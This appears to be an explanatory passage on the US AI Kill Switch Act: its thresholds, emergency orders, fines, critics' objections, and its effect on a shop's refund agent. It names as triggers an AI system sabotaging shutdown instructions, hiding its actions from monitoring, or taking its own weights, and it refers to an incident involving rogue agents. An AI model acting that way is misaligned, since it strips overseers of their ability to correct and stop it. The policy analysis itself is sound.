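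In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill generally covers systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after incidents such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained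 model). Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify.

An order would have to be proportionate. The government might first tell the company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and demand a full shutdown only if the danger justified it. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had done so. Officials could then verify this through audits and inspections. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, according to Reason. The bill applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which equals 25 days of fines at the higher rate.

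Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* lists several AI safety organisations that support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. It adds that the bill would make companies report serious failures.

#### Objections to a mandatory switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion quickly. The Hugging Face attack supports his view. OpenAI took over a week to identify its own agents, and an order from Homeland Security would first have required an official finding and consultation with two other departments. But the bill also requires companies to build and maintain a way to shut a system down, which they could use without waiting for an order. Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own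 systems.

He also worries that companies would do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety, as can happen with any minimum standard. How much this matters here depends on how well companies can already stop their systems, and the OpenAI incident gives some reason to doubt that they can do it well.

Another problem is that a universal switch could not reach copies of a model that people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. It would also attract attackers, since anyone who gained control of it could shut down every business that relied on the model. The bill partly avoids the risk of attack because, as Anadolu points out, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, and each company would keep control of its own systems.

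Read literally, the bill might not have covered one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. That model was unreleased, and the bill, as Anadolu describes it, applies to systems that companies offer to outside users. Whether it covers unreleased models will depend on how the final text defines a system.

This bill would not require the shop to build a switch, but the refund agent would stop mid-task if the government ordered the shop's model provider to suspend the model it uses. Developers might have to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The gate would apply the same six rules to a substitute model. The shop should still rerun its tests before letting the substitute issue refunds, because an older model may fail more tasks or follow more injected instructions. Until then, employees would have to handle refunds by hand.
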